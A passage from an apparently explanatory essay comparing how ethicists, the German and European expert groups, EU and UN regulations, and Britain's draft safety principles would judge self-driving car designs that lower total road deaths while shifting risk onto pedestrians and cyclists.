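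The condition on negligence can exclude a design that meets every group ceiling. In Koopman and Widen's stop-sign example, pedestrians as a group are far safer. But a human driver who rolled through stop signs would be negligent, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to excuse a computer for doing the same because its average is good. Withdrawing such a fleet would lead to more deaths if human drivers replaced it. Setting a deadline for correcting the software would lead to fewer deaths than withdrawal, provided the company could meet it.

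They also have a rule for single crashes. If a crash is unavoidable, the car must not redirect it onto someone who was not already in danger. Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches two pedestrians on a crossing, each of whom has a 50% chance of dying if the car carries straight on. It could steer onto the pavement instead, where one bystander would have a 50% chance of dying. Steering would reduce expected deaths from 1 to 0.5, but the rule forbids it.

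A literal version of the rule would add even more expected deaths when the pavement looked empty. If there were a 1 in 100 chance that someone was standing out of sight behind a parked van, steering would reduce expected deaths from 1 to 0.005, but the rule would forbid it because it would put someone who had been safe at risk. A workable rule would have to allow small risks of this kind, and someone would have to set the limit.

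The rule protects people on the pavement, who have kept away from the traffic and need to be able to rely on that for their safety. This is a better defence of the rule than the risk of sensor error. A car that swerves away from a shadow endangers a real person for nothing, but in the first example steering still lowers expected deaths unless more than half of such alarms are false. The rule would probably cause far fewer extra deaths than a poorly chosen group ceiling, because few crashes offer a choice of this kind.

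### German and European advice

Rule 9 of the German ethics commission's 2017 report similarly prohibits people who take part in creating traffic risks from sacrificing people who have no part in them. It also prohibits software from choosing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and from offsetting one victim against another. But general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be acceptable.

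It is hard to see how software could reduce the number of people hurt without ever offsetting one victim against another. The commission's explanation suggests that minimising the number of victims could be justified if the programming lowered every road user's risk equally. Even the people it later harmed would then have had reason to want it beforehand. Design B meets that condition, since it cuts everyone's risk by a fifth, but Design A doesn't.

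Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations, but its condition for licensing is a positive risk balance. Design A would meet that condition because total deaths fall from 100 to 75. An authority that applied only this condition could therefore approve a design that is hard to reconcile with the commission's reasoning about individuals.

The European expert group that Bonnefon chaired was clearer. It required, under recommendation 1 of its 2020 report, that no category of road user be worse off. This is a group ceiling, so it rules out A.

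Recommendation 5 adds that cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users. If the city's million residents are divided among the groups as before, the mixed fleet would meet the ceiling but conflict with this aim, because it would cut an occupant's annual risk from 100 in a million to 65 and leave a pedestrian's at 100.

Under recommendation 6, a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash may be ethical if it results from the way the car continuously distributes risk in ordinary driving, and if that distribution aims at safer roads and more equality between categories of road users. This is more permissive than Koopman and Widen's rule, because a car could expose a bystander to a small risk to remove a large one from somebody else. The German and European reports were advisory and did not bind manufacturers.

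### European and United Nations rules

EU law defines acceptable risk in a way that is closer to a test of total risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, including those that carry passengers or goods within a set area. As adopted, it defined an unreasonable risk as an increase in the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users compared with a manually driven vehicle in similar services and situations. Requiring similar services and situations should prevent the kind of mismatched comparisons that Koopman and Widen criticise.

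The rule wouldn't by itself prevent a risk shift. On a plain reading, A would pass because it reduces the combined risk to occupants and other road users. A manufacturer also has to meet technical specifications for particular traffic scenarios, so A could still fail for another reason, such as braking too late for a pedestrian. The Commission has amended the regulation since 2022.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle-standards forum approved rules for automated driving that many more countries could use. It approved two parallel texts because countries belong to two different agreements on vehicle rules. An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, without creating unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*). Canada, China, the European Union,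 Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States supported the rules (UN News, 2026, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*).

A rule that names both occupants and other road users could help pedestrians if regulators assess the risk to each group separately. If they add the two risks together, as in the EU definition, a shift like A's could still pass. Even separate assessments might not reveal a rise in cyclist deaths, since cyclists would be grouped with people in other cars.

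The UN approach leaves much of this to the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative said in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after approval than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the January draft of one of the texts.

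That draft requires the system not to cause a collision and, when it can't avoid one, to try to make it less severe. The wording Sidley quotes doesn't settle how to compare a serious injury to one person with lesser injuries to several. It also doesn't directly address redirecting a crash towards a bystander, although a regulator might decide that a car that did this had caused a collision.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected that comparing a car with an imagined competent driver is not enough without objective criteria for the comparison. It also asked for independent checks on safety cases, so that manufacturers are not the only ones deciding whether their cars are safe enough. Like IIHS, it wanted companies to report the miles their systems drive.

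The global technical regulation has no automatic effect on national law, and Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy it into its own regulations. The other text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, provides for approvals that participating countries recognise. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives those countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at once, around the end of January 2027. That is later than UN News indicated in June, when it gave a timescale of about a month. The objection period was still open in early October 2026.

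### Britain's draft principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires more than an improvement on the average driver. The government must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for road safety in Great Britain to be better than it would be without these vehicles. Neither aim includes a separate test for pedestrians, cyclists or any other group.

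Before their 2022 report, the Law Commissions, official bodies that advise on law reform, considered three safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. As the Department for Transport describes them, none of these limits the risk to each group. The fault-based standard could also miss extra rear-end crashes, since police usually blame the driver behind. The people they consulted agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but not on how much safer, so the Commissions recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard.

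In 2025, the department proposed a fairness principle focused on outcomes for different groups, such as cyclists and pedestrians, and most respondents supported it. Two of the ten draft principles it published on 17 June 2026 refer to groups. Principle 6 is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes minimising risk to occupants and other road users while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 requires vehicles to interact safely with everyone, particularly vulnerable road users, and mentions children, older adults and disabled people.

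The word "disproportionate" makes principle 6 weaker than a group ceiling, which rules out any increase. An official could call A's 20% increase for pedestrians and cyclists disproportionate because nobody else faces an increase. A's manufacturer could reply that six additional deaths are proportionate to the 31 the design prevents. The draft doesn't specify which comparison to make.

Elsewhere in the consultation, the department takes the stricter position that it believes the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, which would exclude A. But the law will require the transport secretary to have "particular regard" to the principles themselves when deciding whether a vehicle can travel safely. The principles are considerations to weigh, and the draft sets no minimum level of safety for any group.

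The department also decided against a numerical target for overall safety. It argued that British trials would be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term, that crash rates vary between types of road, and that some police forces' records are unreliable. Collision figures would also arrive too late to help with a vehicle's initial approval. All these problems would be worse for a target for a single group, since each group has fewer crashes than the total.

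Instead, the department plans to assess how vehicles behave. The British agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing vehicles with drivers good enough to train as examiners. Such tests can protect a group before anyone dies. For example, an examiner could fail a car for passing too close to a cyclist, without waiting for crash records. But a short test is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears once in a million encounters, even if that fault causes several deaths a year across a large fleet.

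Testing behaviour also avoids a problem with using careful drivers as a numerical baseline. Suppose careful drivers would cause 30% fewer deaths in every group in the invented city than its present drivers do. The ceilings would fall to 42 deaths among occupants, 17.5 among pedestrians, 3.5 among cyclists and 7 among people in other vehicles. B would exceed all of them, so the authority would have to reject it and keep the present drivers, even though B would save 20 lives a year. The department used a similar argument about delay when it rejected a standard above that of careful and competent drivers. Careful driving is still the reference point in Principle 10, because any data on human drivers should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

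After approval, the government will have to publish a yearly report on how well the vehicles meet the Act's two aims and the principles. If a report gave only total deaths, A would look successful. A table of deaths and serious injuries for each group, with the distance the vehicles had driven, would show where risk might have shifted, even in years when the numbers were too small to prove it.

The deadline for comments was 9 September 2026 (UK government, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). Lightwood told Parliament that the government would submit the final principles for approval in 2027, depending on the outcome of the consultation (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Ministers could still delete "disproportionate" from principle 6, which would bring it much closer to a group ceiling.
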